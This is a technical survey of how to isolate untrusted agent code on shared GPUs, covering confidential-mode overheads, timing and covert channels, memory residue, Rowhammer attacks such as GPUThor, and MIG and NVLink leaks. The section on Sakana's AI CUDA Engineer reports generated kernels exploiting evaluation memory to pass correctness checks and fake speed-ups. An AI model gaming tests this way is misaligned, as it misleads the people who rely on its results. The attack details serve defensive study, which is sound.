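| GPU and source | Work | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| H100, Yang and colleagues | Copying data | 5.8 times as long on average |
| | Launching a GPU kernel | 1.42 times as long on average |
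| | Running a GPU kernel | 0.48% longer on average |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | Serving language models, tuned software | 1–3% lower throughput |
| | Serving language models, unmodified software | 30–40% lower throughput |
| | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% overhead |
| B300, Yin and Wang | Large matrix multiplication | 0.2% slower |
| | Serving language models | 13–27% lower throughput |

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai traced much of confidential mode's slowdown on a single GPU to kernel launches. Submitting one kernel took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. They also ran a workload imitating a language model generating text, with about 181 launches per step. Each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode when the program submitted every launch separately, but 1.04 times as long when it submitted them all at once as a recorded sequence.

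Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, found a similar problem with data copies. Serving software normally saves time by running several copies at once, but in confidential mode the copies within one context run one at a time. Turning off one scheduling option recovered 57% of the lost throughput in their main test. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs, so the large effects are more reliable than the exact percentages. The two studies also used different models and software, so the gap between 1–3% and 13–27% reflects tuning more than the GPUs.

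Agent code is unlikely to be well tuned. A generated script may make many small copies or use unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU on demand. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPU kernels with unified memory took 5.29 times as long as ordinary ones with confidential mode off and 189 times as long with it on. An operator who gives every session a new sandbox must also start a confidential machine and check its attestation each time, and Asad and Grunseid's figures include neither step.

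### What the host can learn from timing

Encryption hides the contents of traffic between the CPU and GPU but not its timing. Hunt and colleagues demonstrated the resulting leak on ResNet50, a network that classifies images. The network processes an image in layers, each corresponding roughly to one GPU kernel. An attacker who controls the host's software sees only when each kernel finishes, but can run their own images through the network and train a second model to guess an image's category from these times.

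With two possible categories, the guesses were right 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were right 55% of the time with three categories and 42% with four. With thirty, they were still right more than 1.9 times as often as chance would predict. The useful information was in the pattern of individual times, since the total running time was almost useless for guessing. Hunt and colleagues suspect that the AMD GPU they used multiplies by zero at a different speed than by other numbers, which would make a layer's time depend on the picture. The attack was much weaker in preliminary tests on NVIDIA GPUs. The experiment therefore demonstrates a kind of leak but does not estimate how much a current NVIDIA system reveals.

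Telekine is a defence that makes the traffic look the same whatever the data. The application runs on the customer's own computer and sends encrypted commands to the GPU through a program on the host, which the customer need not trust. Telekine reduces every request to either GPU kernel launches or data copies, and makes all commands of each kind the same size. It sends them on a fixed schedule, for example 16 launches every 3 milliseconds and 4 MB of data in each direction every 6 milliseconds. If the application has nothing to send, Telekine sends launches that do nothing and copies of meaningless data.

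A program normally copies a result back as soon as the calculation ends, which would reveal to the host when it ended. Telekine instead keeps copying from the GPU at the scheduled times and checks a tag on the customer's computer to see whether the result has arrived. The copies look the same to the host whether or not they contain the result.

In the notation used for noninterference, the observer here is the host, and Telekine makes the host's list of outputs and times independent of the input, but only for work on the same schedule. Hunt and colleagues used different schedules for machine learning and graph algorithms, so the host can tell which kind of work is running. The host can also see the length of the whole job unless the customer chooses to disguise it. Compared with an unprotected GPU in the customer's own machine, the performance penalty was 10–22% for training image models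 and 18–41% for graph algorithms. The example schedule moves about 670 MB per second each way even when there is no work.

Telekine also depends on functions that a GPU would have to provide, such as hiding from the host when a GPU kernel finishes and taking commands from the queue at a fixed rate. A GPU's confidential mode alone doesn't provide the same guarantee. Yang and colleagues found that launches in confidential mode still involve hypervisor calls, which the host can time.

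### A neighbour is a different observer

All these protections defend against the host. A neighbour on the same GPU can time its own use of the caches and memory, and Telekine's fixed schedule doesn't change what that neighbour observes. The dummy launches do no work, so the real GPU kernels still fill the L2 cache at times and in patterns that can depend on the data. Conversely, a GPU that reset all its state between customers could protect them from each other while leaving every customer's data readable by the host.

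Volos and colleagues excluded side channels from *Graviton*'s guarantees. Hunt and colleagues assumed that programs running at the same time on a GPU could not learn anything from each other. They suggested forbidding simultaneous use as the safe way to ensure this. Yang and colleagues note that side channels remain possible in NVIDIA's confidential mode.

NVIDIA restricts some timing tools in that mode. Asad and Grunseid report that, by design, CUDA's usual timing function becomes unreliable and profiling tools, which record what a GPU is doing, partly turn off. But they still timed their experiments with a clock register on the GPU and with wall-clock time, and hostile code could do the same.

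Current confidential systems mostly avoid the problem by not sharing a GPU between tenants. In Yang and colleagues' system, one virtual machine holds the whole GPU. Yin and Wang list three options for confidential customers: a single GPU, a whole group of connected GPUs, or, on the B300, a set of one, two, four or eight. The list includes nothing smaller than a whole GPU and doesn't mention MIG, so it leaves open whether NVIDIA supports confidential mode on MIG instances. An operator who wants both should confirm support on the exact GPU and driver version. gVisor may be a further obstacle, since its documentation lists the device files used mainly for MIG as unsupported.

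Even if the combination works, encryption would protect the data on its way to each instance but would not reduce timing leaks between instances. An operator who promises to protect customers from one another needs evidence about the parts of the GPU those customers share, and an attestation report doesn't contain it.

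## Keeping one job out of another's memory

If another program on the same GPU can read customer A's data directly, it doesn't need to infer that data from timing. To prevent this, the GPU has to confine each program to its own memory, someone has to erase the data each program leaves behind, and the memory chips have to keep the values programs write to them.

### Separate page tables

The driver's page tables determine which physical memory a program can reach. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that every context on an NVIDIA GPU has its own set of page tables, stored in device memory. Each entry covers a page of 4 KB, 64 KB or 2 MB and contains the page's physical location and flags, such as whether the program may write to the page and whether the page is in device memory or the computer's main memory.

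If none of B's page-table entries points to the physical page that holds A's payroll file, no address B tries can reach the file, because an address without an entry only causes a fault. B therefore reads the same values whatever the file contains, which is noninterference for stored values. The driver must not give B a page that A is still using, and must clear the page before B gets it later. The argument also assumes that only the driver can change the page tables, and that a read returns whatever a program last wrote to that location.

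### Bounds checks in a shared address space

Some systems run several tenants' GPU kernels at the same time inside one context, which leaves less of the GPU idle than running them in turn. The kernels then share page tables, so an address that works for one works for the others. Because the page tables don't protect tenants from each other, software has to check every read and write. A generated kernel running inside a serving engine shares the engine's page tables in the same way.

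Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues (2024) built such a system, *Guardian*, for NVIDIA GPUs. A replacement for the CUDA library passes each tenant's requests to a manager, the only process that uses the GPU. The manager reserves all the device memory, gives each tenant one contiguous partition and checks the addresses in every copy request. Another program rewrites the tenants' GPU kernels before they run. It doesn't need the source code because it works on PTX, an intermediate form of GPU code that NVIDIA's closed-source libraries also contain.

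The rewritten GPU kernel adjusts each address immediately before using it:

fenced address = (address AND mask) OR base

A 16 MB partition might start at the hexadecimal address 7fa2d0000000. The last six digits of an address give a position within the partition, so the mask keeps those digits and sets the rest to zero. The base then supplies 7fa2d0 as the first six digits. If hostile code tries to read 7fa2cf001234, which is in the partition below, it reads 7fa2d0001234 in its own partition instead.

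The result always starts with the tenant's own six digits, so the fence works for every address a program could calculate. This proves that the two added instructions are correct, but the operator still has to trust the program that inserts them, the compiler that turns PTX into machine code, and the manager.

Guardian also has gaps that hostile code could exploit. Pavlidakis and colleagues left protecting heap, constant, texture and unified memory for future work because machine-learning frameworks rarely use them. An attacker can use them deliberately, so the manager would have to reject any GPU kernel that uses them. Guardian removes NVIDIA's own library from the program's search path, but agent code could bring another copy, so the sandbox would have to block the GPU's device files. Blocking them would also stop the agent's code from sending requests directly to the driver.

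The two instructions take about 8 cycles, compared with 220–350 for a read from device memory. In tests on machine-learning programs, Pavlidakis and colleagues measured an average overhead of 9%, part of which came from redirecting requests to the manager. An ordinary comparison against the partition's limits can report a bad address, which the fence can't, but it made programs take about 1.7 times as long. When several programs shared the GPU, Guardian was 4.84% slower than MPS and, on average, 23% faster than time slicing. The fast fence requires partition sizes that are powers of two, so a tenant that needs 9 GB occupies 16 GB.

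### What a program leaves behind

Page tables and bounds checks limit where a program can read, but the memory it is allowed to read may still hold the previous user's data. Whoever reassigns that memory should clear it, because the previous program may have crashed before it could.

| Place | What may remain | Who has to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | The last values of finished threads | The hardware or driver, before another context's threads start |
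| Scratch memory | Inputs, weights and intermediate results | The hardware or driver, between contexts; if they don't, each GPU kernel before it ends |
| L1 and L2 caches | Copies of data from device memory | The hardware or driver, by writing back or discarding the copies before the memory changes hands |
| Address-translation caches | Old translations, which could lead to a page that now belongs to someone else | The driver, whenever a page changes hands |
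| Device memory | Files, prompts, KV caches, weights, and the saved state of paused contexts | The driver, before it gives a page to another context |
| Framework memory pools | Data that a program has released but the framework still holds | The framework or serving engine, before it reuses the memory for another user |
| The computer's main memory | Data on its way to or from the GPU, and pages moved out when the GPU was full | The host's operating system and driver |

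Framework memory pools are an easily overlooked way for one customer's data to reach another. PyTorch and similar frameworks keep released memory for later use because requesting more from the driver is slow. That memory still belongs to the same process, so the driver doesn't clear it when the framework reuses it for a different customer. For the same reason, the manager in a system like Guardian, which holds all the device memory, has to clear each partition before reassigning it.

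Clearing device memory between sessions takes little time. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for generated GPU kernels, gives the peak memory bandwidth of one H100 version as about 3.35 TB per second. At that rate, overwriting 80 GB takes about 24 milliseconds. Contexts that take turns keep their own pages, so the driver doesn't have to clear device memory at every switch, but the next context will use the same registers and scratch memory. Data left in a cache can also affect the next context's timing even if that context can't read it, which is a separate reason to flush caches between turns.

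### LeftoverLocals

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), of the security company Trail of Bits, showed in *LeftoverLocals* that a program can read what another process left in a GPU's scratch memory if nothing clears it. They wrote one program that filled the scratch memory with a known number and another, run as a separate process, that copied out whatever it found there. The second program recovered the number on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google confirmed that the flaw, CVE-2023-4969, also affected some GPUs from Imagination.

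NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and Sorensen and Khlaaf found no leak on the two Intel GPUs they tested. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, which may explain why the company had already dealt with the problem.

On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each run of the attacker's GPU kernel recovered about 5.5 MB, all of the card's scratch memory. This added up to 181 MB during one query to a language model with 7 billion parameters. Sorensen and Khlaaf used the data to reconstruct the model's response with high precision, even when the victim was in a different container. Their method requires a model with public weights, because the attacker recovers the input to the last layer and uses the weights to repeat the final calculation.

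The GPUs in this study generally finish one kernel before they start the next, so the attacker and the victim were already taking turns when the leak occurred. Taking turns is therefore not enough to satisfy even the untimed form of noninterference. Metal Sandbox, which queues agents' GPU work on Apple computers, would be exposed to this leak on any machine that lacks a fix.

On 1 February 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf listed the state of the repairs:

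| Vendor | State of the repairs |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixes in the A17 and M3 processors; a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked when retested on 10 January |
| AMD | Devices still affected; the company was investigating mitigations |
| Qualcomm | A firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | A fix in a software release of December 2023 |

Operators of these GPUs should check the vendor's current notice for their exact device. If no fix exists, programs can overwrite their scratch memory at the end of every GPU kernel. But a compiler may remove those writes because the program never reads the result, and few users have tools to inspect the final GPU code.

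### A test that left the answer in memory

Data left in memory can also cause trouble within one program, where page tables aren't meant to help. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and an evolutionary search to produce fast GPU kernels. Outside analysts couldn't reproduce some of the claimed speed-ups. Sakana then acknowledged, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, the exploit let generated code avoid the correctness check.

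The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a pattern that fits this account, but doesn't attribute it to Sakana. A benchmark runs a reference program to produce the correct answer, then runs the generated GPU kernel and compares the results. If both use the same memory for their output, a kernel that does nothing leaves the correct answer in place, so it passes the test and appears extremely fast.

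An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, so it can select such a kernel without any attacker. Sakana said it had made the test software more robust. A follow-up by Lange and colleagues, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), still found that generated GPU kernels could exploit loopholes in KernelBench for fake speed-ups of 50–120 times.

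A test can prevent this trick by filling the output memory with wrong values before the generated code runs. To stop code from searching the rest of memory for the answer, the test needs a separate process, as in Xing and colleagues' strictest test mode.

### Changing memory without access to it

Rowhammer is a flaw in memory chips that lets a program change data it has no permission to access. The chips store each bit as an electrical charge and arrange the bits in rows. Repeatedly reading one row can drain charge from nearby rows until some of their bits flip. The program needs access only to its own rows, so every address it uses can pass a page-table lookup or a Guardian check.

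In 2025, an attack called GPUHammer flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 and made another user's model less accurate. On the same type of card, with error correction turned off, Lin, Yan and colleagues flipped bits in one of the attacker's own page-table entries so that it pointed to another page of the page tables. The attacker's program could then edit its own page tables, and so read and write anything in device memory.

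They used this access in several ways:

- While the attacker and victim took turns on the GPU, they stole secret keys from NVIDIA's cuPQC cryptography library.
- They copied the weights of a language model from device memory.
- They changed one instruction in a mathematics library, which reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero.
- They corrupted data that the driver on the CPU trusts and gained root access, or full administrator control, on the host. This worked even with the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which main memory a GPU can access, turned on.

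The last attack assumed a GPU connected directly to the host. With GPU passthrough, the same method should give the attacker control of the virtual machine but not the host.

### Why error correction was not enough

The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction (ECC) after GPUHammer. ECC, which stores extra check bits with the data, uses about 6% of the memory on these cards and slows programs by up to 10%. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

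In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) developed a more intensive attack and tested it on four NVIDIA workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. They attacked four banks (sections of a memory chip) on each card, for 24 hours per bank. GPUHammer had produced about 16 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000.

| Card | Flips per GB, ECC off | 16-byte blocks with two flips, ECC off | Time to gain full access, ECC off | Result with ECC on |
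|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 1.1 minutes | 94 uncorrectable errors and 1 silent corruption; root access to the host |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 0.6 minutes | Not tested |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 1.2 minutes | Not tested |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 1.2 minutes | Not tested |

Results from Lin, Qu and colleagues suggest that ECC on the A6000 protects each 16-byte block with one byte of check bits. It can repair one flipped bit per block and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip of a different bit, in which case the GPU flips that bit too and continues with corrupted data. The researchers used this silent corruption to gain root access to the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

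An attacker could also exploit errors that the GPU detected. The GPU eventually stops all work and needs a reset, but GPU kernels can keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds. That was long enough to gain root access with the IOMMU off. Even without taking over the machine, an attacker could crash the A6000 about once an hour.

ECC did make the attack much slower. Finding suitable flips on the A6000 took about four days, although the final stage took less than two minutes. Lin, Qu and colleagues also assumed a machine with a single tenant, where the layout of GPU memory is predictable. The attack may be harder on a busy shared card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports root access on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The other three were cloud cards, and the researchers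 couldn't enable ECC on them.

A sudden rise in corrected ECC errors can warn an operator of an attack. But the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and silent corruption doesn't trigger the GPU's repair process for bad rows. The researchers also advise operators not to share cards between tenants and to restrict untrusted CUDA programs, according to The Hacker News. For an operator whose service is running such programs, that means giving each customer a separate card and a virtual machine.

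### Which memory remains untested

Lin, Qu and colleagues tested 1 GB of memory on each of several other GPUs and found no bit flips. These included the A10, L4 and L40, the RTX 4090 with GDDR6X memory, and the A30 with HBM2, a stacked memory used in data-centre GPUs. These cards may resist Rowhammer, or they may have defences that a different attack could bypass.

Neither paper reports tests of GDDR7, or of the HBM3 and HBM3e memory used in most of NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs. HBM3 and GDDR7 support additional error correction inside the memory chip, but researchers have flipped bits in DDR5, a type of CPU memory with a similar feature. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's server GPUs can also confine a detected error to the program that triggered it. This reduces the damage from crashes but doesn't stop silent corruption.

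### What this does to a proof

A proof that page tables separate A from B applies to a machine only if every read returns the value last written to that location. Rowhammer breaks this condition, because B's reads of its own memory can change A's data or a page-table entry. The condition can still fail when A and B take turns, as the cuPQC theft shows.

The original proof would apply again if we assumed only that no 16-byte block ever has more than one flipped bit, because ECC would then correct every error. The attacks on the A6000 rule out this assumption for that card, and the many double flips on the A5000 make it implausible there too.

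A better assumption would be that a program can open a row only a limited number of times before the hardware refreshes its neighbours. On the four vulnerable cards, the lowest number of openings that flipped a bit ranged from 12,300 to 15,800. Memory that counts how often each row opens could enforce a limit well below that, although the overhead on GPUs is still unknown. The proof would also need evidence that no weaker row exists, which tests on a few banks can't provide.

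Flipped bits could even leak data without damaging the page tables. Whether a bit flips depends partly on the values stored in nearby rows. Lin, Qu and colleagues suggest that this could reveal a neighbour's data, but they didn't test it. In principle, B would only have to look for flips in its own memory.

The specimen claim therefore needs another hardware assumption, that device memory keeps its values and B's reads reveal nothing about nearby rows, whatever pattern of accesses B uses. The first part is false for the four workstation cards with ECC off, and for the A6000 even with ECC on. For a GPU with HBM3, an operator would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurance or commission a test.

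## Dividing one device into partitions

Separate page tables and cleared memory stop B from reading A's data directly, but B can still time the hardware that both customers use. Programs running at the same time on an ordinary GPU compete for the caches, the memory controllers and the connections between them. NVIDIA's MIG is meant to remove this competition by giving each customer a separate piece of the chip.

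### What a MIG instance contains

NVIDIA introduced MIG in 2020 with the A100 (Ampere generation). It released a second version, designed to work with confidential computing, in 2022 with the H100 (Hopper generation). Some GPUs allow at most four instances instead of seven.

According to Gu and colleagues, each instance has its own hardware along the path of a memory read. A thread runs on one of its instance's SMs. If the data isn't in that SM's L1 cache, the request goes through the instance's own ports into the crossbar, the switch between the SMs and the L2 cache, and then to one of the instance's own slices of the L2 cache. If the data isn't there either, one of the instance's own memory controllers fetches it from device memory over a channel that no other instance uses. Miao, Zhang and colleagues add in *Veiled Pathways* that each instance has its own copy engine and its own share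 of the engines that process video and images.

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA claims that programs in different MIG instances do not interfere with each other in the L2 cache, and its white paper on confidential computing lists cache side channels as mitigated. Most cache attacks depend on eviction, in which the victim's activity pushes the attacker's data out of the cache. Gu and colleagues confirmed by experiment that a program in one MIG instance can't evict another instance's data, so MIG prevents eviction-based attacks between instances.

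With a perfect partition, the duration of each of B's steps would depend only on hardware inside B's instance, and nothing A did could change that hardware's state. B would then receive the same values at the same times whatever A ran, so the operator would need no resets, padding or turns. This requires every part of the chip that affects B's timing to be inside the partition, and NVIDIA doesn't document its memory system in enough detail for outsiders to check. Researchers have nonetheless found several shared parts, any one of which is enough to disprove the claim.

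Partitioning also limits the memory and compute available to each tenant, even when it works. An 80 GB GPU divided into seven instances leaves about 10 GB for each, too little for the 35 GB model in the earlier table of secrets. B also can't use SMs that A leaves idle.

### Address translation and the PCIe link

*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) reported an early exception. As Gu and colleagues summarise it, instances on Ampere GPUs shared the last level of the address-translation cache, and a program in one instance could compete for space there to work out which neural network another instance was using. The attack worked only while the other instance was loading its model. NVIDIA says that it has closed this channel on Hopper GPUs, but it is safest to assume that the channel is still open on A100s and A30s.

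MIG also leaves the PCIe link undivided. Miao and colleagues split an A100 into seven instances and timed a copy from main memory to one of them. The copy time grew roughly in proportion to the number of instances copying at once, so each instance could detect the others' traffic. A sender in one instance used this effect to transmit data to a receiver in another at 6,800 bits per second with a 3.3% error rate.

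Researchers also identified which of 12 language models a neighbour was running, with 93.75% accuracy. The neighbour's software kept weights in main memory and moved them to the GPU as needed, which produced a different traffic pattern for each model. They read those patterns from NVIDIA's monitoring library, which lets ordinary users see how much data has recently crossed the link between main memory and the GPU.

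A model that fits in device memory causes little PCIe traffic while it answers requests, so this side channel would reveal much less about it. A cooperating sender could still use the link to signal, because it can create traffic at any time. Giving each instance a fixed share of the link would prevent the interference, but would also stop an instance from using bandwidth that its neighbours aren't using.

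### Video engines and the memory clock

MPS divides much less of the GPU than MIG does. MPS clients share the caches, memory bandwidth, scheduling hardware, and video and image engines. Miao and colleagues used the monitoring library to measure how busy the video decoder was while a user browsed websites that play videos automatically. From those readings, they identified with 89% accuracy which of 40 websites was open. On an A100 in MPS mode, the load on the image engine differed depending on which of four networks a neighbour was training.

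Miao and colleagues built another covert channel from the clock speed of the GPU's memory. The sender signalled by keeping the memory at high speed for longer or shorter periods, and the receiver looked up the current speed. The channel carried only half a bit per second, and the tests used a desktop RTX 3080 in MPS mode, so they don't demonstrate a leak between MIG instances. But they illustrate a general limit of partitioning. If all the memory on a device runs from one clock, every customer can see the clock speed even when each has separate memory. Miao and colleagues considered a separate clock for each partition, but expect it to take up a lot of space on the chip.

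### Memory barriers on the H100

Gu and colleagues looked for interference in the L2 cache, the part that NVIDIA describes as protected. In one instance of an H100, they ran a GPU kernel that did nothing but count, and recorded its cache requests with NVIDIA's profiler. Meanwhile, a program in another instance performed various operations. Ordinary reads and writes didn't change the number of requests, but launching GPU kernels, copying or freeing memory, and creating contexts raised it from about 2,000 to as many as 43,000.

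Nearly all the extra requests were memory barriers. A GPU may reorder a program's reads and writes, and a barrier makes it finish the earlier ones before it starts the later ones. Gu and colleagues infer that launches and similar operations issue barriers automatically, and that each barrier triggers work in every instance's part of the L2 cache. So although MIG separates the data in the cache, some commands still affect the whole cache.

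The profiler usually requires administrator rights, so the researchers looked for an effect that a program in another instance could time without them. While another instance launched GPU kernels continuously, one type of read took 0.7% longer on average. This difference was steady enough for a covert channel with a capacity of about 1,570 bits per second. With two other busy programs on the GPU, the capacity fell to between 770 and 930 bits per second.

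The same signal also reveals a lot about innocent programs, because each language model launches GPU kernels in a distinctive timing pattern. The observer identified which of 20 models a neighbour was running with an F1 score of 94%, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications. For one of those models, GPT-Neo 1.3B, the observer also counted the output tokens exactly 97.4% of the time. Counting tokens this way requires a server that handles one request at a time. If the server processes several together, the observer can see a set of lengths but can't match them to requests.

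An H200 behaved the same way. On the older A100 and A30, barriers also slowed reads in other instances, but launching a GPU kernel didn't issue a barrier. The attack on language models therefore failed on these older GPUs, but the covert channel still worked. An operator who tested these GPUs only with benign programs might have concluded that they were safe.

A customer can make the side channel harder to use by renting a second instance that issues barriers at random, or by merging many short GPU kernels into a few long ones. Neither measure limits how much a neighbour can learn or restrains a program that is trying to send data.

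NVIDIA's white paper lists MIG as an official configuration for confidential computing. Gu and colleagues couldn't test whether the leak persists in that configuration because NVIDIA had not released the driver for it when they wrote. They also had no access to AMD's MI300X, which offers a similar kind of partition.

### Page migration on the GH200

NVIDIA's GH200 combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module, and the GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. The GPU counts its reads from each region of CPU memory. When a count reaches 256, the default threshold, the GPU alerts the driver, which moves the 64 KB page that the program read last into device memory, where reads are faster. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all MIG instances share both the counters and the driver.

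The hardware has only 256 counters, in eight sets of 32, and each tracks a 2 MB region. If A's program touches enough regions, the hardware reassigns the counter that was tracking B's page and loses B's count. B's page then stays in CPU memory when it should have moved, so B can infer that A was active. This is the channel of about 8,500 bits per second used in the earlier calculation.

The driver provides another channel. It handles page moves in sequential stages, some of which wait for locks that other requests may be holding. Two programs in different instances exchanged about 8,100 bits per second by delaying each other's moves, with a 4% error rate, but only about half the runs succeeded.

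The observer could also use delays in the driver to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with up to 94% accuracy. A classifier trained on one provider's GH200 and tested on another's was still right 72% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The observer could also recognise which of 25 CPU benchmarks a neighbour was running, with up to 89% accuracy, although that neighbour wasn't using the GPU.

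The counters keep their values after a program ends and return to zero only when a program starts on a GPU that nobody else is using. On a busy GPU, a customer's program can therefore start with counts left by an earlier customer. Customers who take turns would need a reset that also clears these counters.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it does not consider them a security issue. It reasoned that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attacks don't require a shared NVLink connection, and that tenants on machines with several GH200s could still delay one another through the driver.

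The word "coarse" fits most of the side-channel attacks, which recognise programs and estimate lengths without reading any data. Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect that a refined version could count a victim's memory accesses to within 5%. But NVIDIA's reply doesn't address a cooperating sender, which could transmit a 256-bit key in a fraction of a second. An operator who must assume that agent code is hostile can't treat these channels as harmless.

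NVIDIA could fix the hardware by giving each instance its own counters. The driver is harder to divide. NVIDIA's vGPU software gives each tenant a virtual machine with its own driver, but it doesn't support Arm-based systems such as the GH200, so tenants who share a GH200 through MIG run in containers on one common driver. Even with vGPU, all tenants share a manager on the host, and the delays might reappear there.

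### A whole GPU for each customer

Giving each customer a whole GPU avoids the leaks inside the device, but GPUs in one server may still be connected to each other. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), Dutta and colleagues attacked the L2 cache of one GPU from another. According to Gu and colleagues, this attack requires access to device memory on the victim's GPU, so an operator can prevent it by blocking that access between customers.

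A program that is blocked from another program's memory can still detect its traffic on a shared link. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) studied NVLink on a server with eight P100 GPUs and on Google Cloud machines with eight V100s. When two programs used the same link, each slowed the other. A cooperating pair used this effect to send about 70,600 bits per second with 4.78% errors. That transmission rate is more than four times the highest that Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured between MIG instances.

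NVLink also has performance counters, some of which add up the traffic of every program on the link. An observer used these totals to identify which of 18 applications was running, with an F1 score of 97.8%.

The counters leaked information even between virtual machines on Google Cloud. The two machines did not communicate, but an unused NVLink connection joined their separate GPUs. The observer could identify, with an F1 score above 88%, which 3D character the neighbour was rendering. NVIDIA had already released a driver update that can stop ordinary users from reading the counters, but cloud customers can choose their own driver, so the observer could install an older version. To protect other customers, the restriction has to be in hardware or software that the observer doesn't control.

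The virtual machines prevented the observer from competing for the link directly, so the timing channel did not cross between them. Zhang and colleagues left the A100's version of NVLink, and the switches that connect GPUs in many larger servers, for later work. Their rates are therefore weak evidence about current servers, but operators have no grounds to assume that newer links are safe.

### Leaks through the host's memory

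GPUs in one machine share main memory even if no link connects them. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a workstation with two RTX 6000 Ada cards, each behind its own IOMMU. A program on one GPU timed reads from its own buffer in main memory while the other GPU wrote elsewhere in that memory. The reads, the writes and the IOMMUs' address-translation lookups all passed through one memory controller.

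Song and colleagues reported many results as an AUC, the probability that a random reading under one condition is higher than a random reading under another. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. When the neighbour wrote at a constant 4 GB per second, the observer could distinguish writes spread over many pages from writes to a few pages with an AUC of 1.000. The readings typically differed by 80 nanoseconds.

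The number of pages matters because the IOMMU caches only a limited number of translations and has to look up the rest in main memory. When the researchers turned off translation, the AUC for many-page writes against an idle neighbour fell to 0.57, and it returned to 1.00 when they turned translation back on. They conclude that the lookups cause the delay, although they did not observe the lookups. The IOMMU also keeps each GPU out of other customers' main memory, so turning it off isn't a sensible remedy.

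The scores vary widely with what the observer wants to learn:

| Target | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a test program is writing, observed from a separate container | AUC 1.000 | Steady artificial traffic |
| The same, observed by another Unix user | AUC 0.955 | Steady artificial traffic |
| When a language model is generating text | AUC 0.888 | Part of the model's data kept in main memory |
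| Length of each answer | Rank correlation of 0.99 | Only when the observer could separate the requests; the whole attack worked on six of nine attempts |
| Whether the model refused a request | Up to 95.5% accuracy, averaged over refusals and answers | A small model with short refusals; no signal from Mistral-7B, which rarely refused |
| Activity of a production server (vLLM with LMCache) | AUC 0.495–0.497 | Traffic in short bursts |

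Detecting a refusal reveals something about the user's prompt, so it can be more intrusive than counting tokens. But the attacks that inferred answer length and detected refusals worked only when main memory was already busy or the observer made it busy. The production server leaked nothing measurable in four configurations. In a separate test with artificial traffic, the signal disappeared when writes averaged less than about 2 GB per second.

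A cooperating sender can write as steadily as needed, so the result for the production server doesn't limit the covert channel. One pair of programs sent 512 bits at 20 bits per second without an error. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key takes about 13 seconds.

The receiver doesn't need a GPU, since a program on the CPU detected a GPU's writes with an AUC of 0.93. Agent code in a CPU-only sandbox may therefore be able to observe GPU customers on the same host. To rule this out, an operator has to run those sandboxes on other machines or keep them off the memory controllers that the GPU customers use.

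Song and colleagues found that separate memory controllers almost eliminate the signal. On a server with two CPU sockets, each with its own memory, a neighbour on the same controller added 336 nanoseconds to a typical read of 845 nanoseconds, while a neighbour on the other controller added 0.3. But such a server can serve only two customers who distrust each other, however many GPUs it holds (the test server had six).

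Another defense tested was to make a program touch the same amount of memory whatever its secret was. With 256 MiB of constant activity, even an observer who retrained on the disguised traffic did no better than chance. The effect on speed and energy use is unknown. More importantly, the program that holds the secret has to apply the disguise, so this defense can protect a well-behaved model server but can't confine hostile agent code.

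### Why removing clocks is not enough

Since many of these leaks depend on precise timing, an operator might try to keep untrusted code from reading a clock. NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts some timing tools but leaves others usable. Removing every clock would hinder agents that write GPU kernels, because they need to measure how fast those kernels run.

*MEMORY DISORDER* (Siddens, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a leak that needs no clock. It uses the reordering that memory barriers exist to prevent. Suppose one thread writes a new value to location x and then to location y, while another thread reads y and then x. If the reader finds the new value in y but the old value in x, the hardware has reordered the operations. How often this happens depends on how heavily other programs are using the memory system, so a program can detect their activity by counting reorderings.

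The researchers found a signal on all six devices they tested, three CPUs and one GPU from each of Apple, NVIDIA and AMD. On an Apple M3 GPU, they built a covert channel that sent 16 bits per second with 95% accuracy, and could recognise which neural network another program was running. On Intel CPUs, they estimate that a more refined version could approach 30,000 bits per second. The evidence for NVIDIA is weaker, because they found a signal on an RTX 4070 but built no complete attack, and they did not test MIG instances.

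Attackers have other ways to measure time without a clock. Siddens and colleagues note that two threads with shared memory are often enough to build a precise timer. On the GH200, Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured delays in the driver by counting how many reads they could complete before a page moved. Making clocks less precise also doesn't stop attacks that use slow signals. The attack that recognised websites from the video decoder needed only five readings per second.

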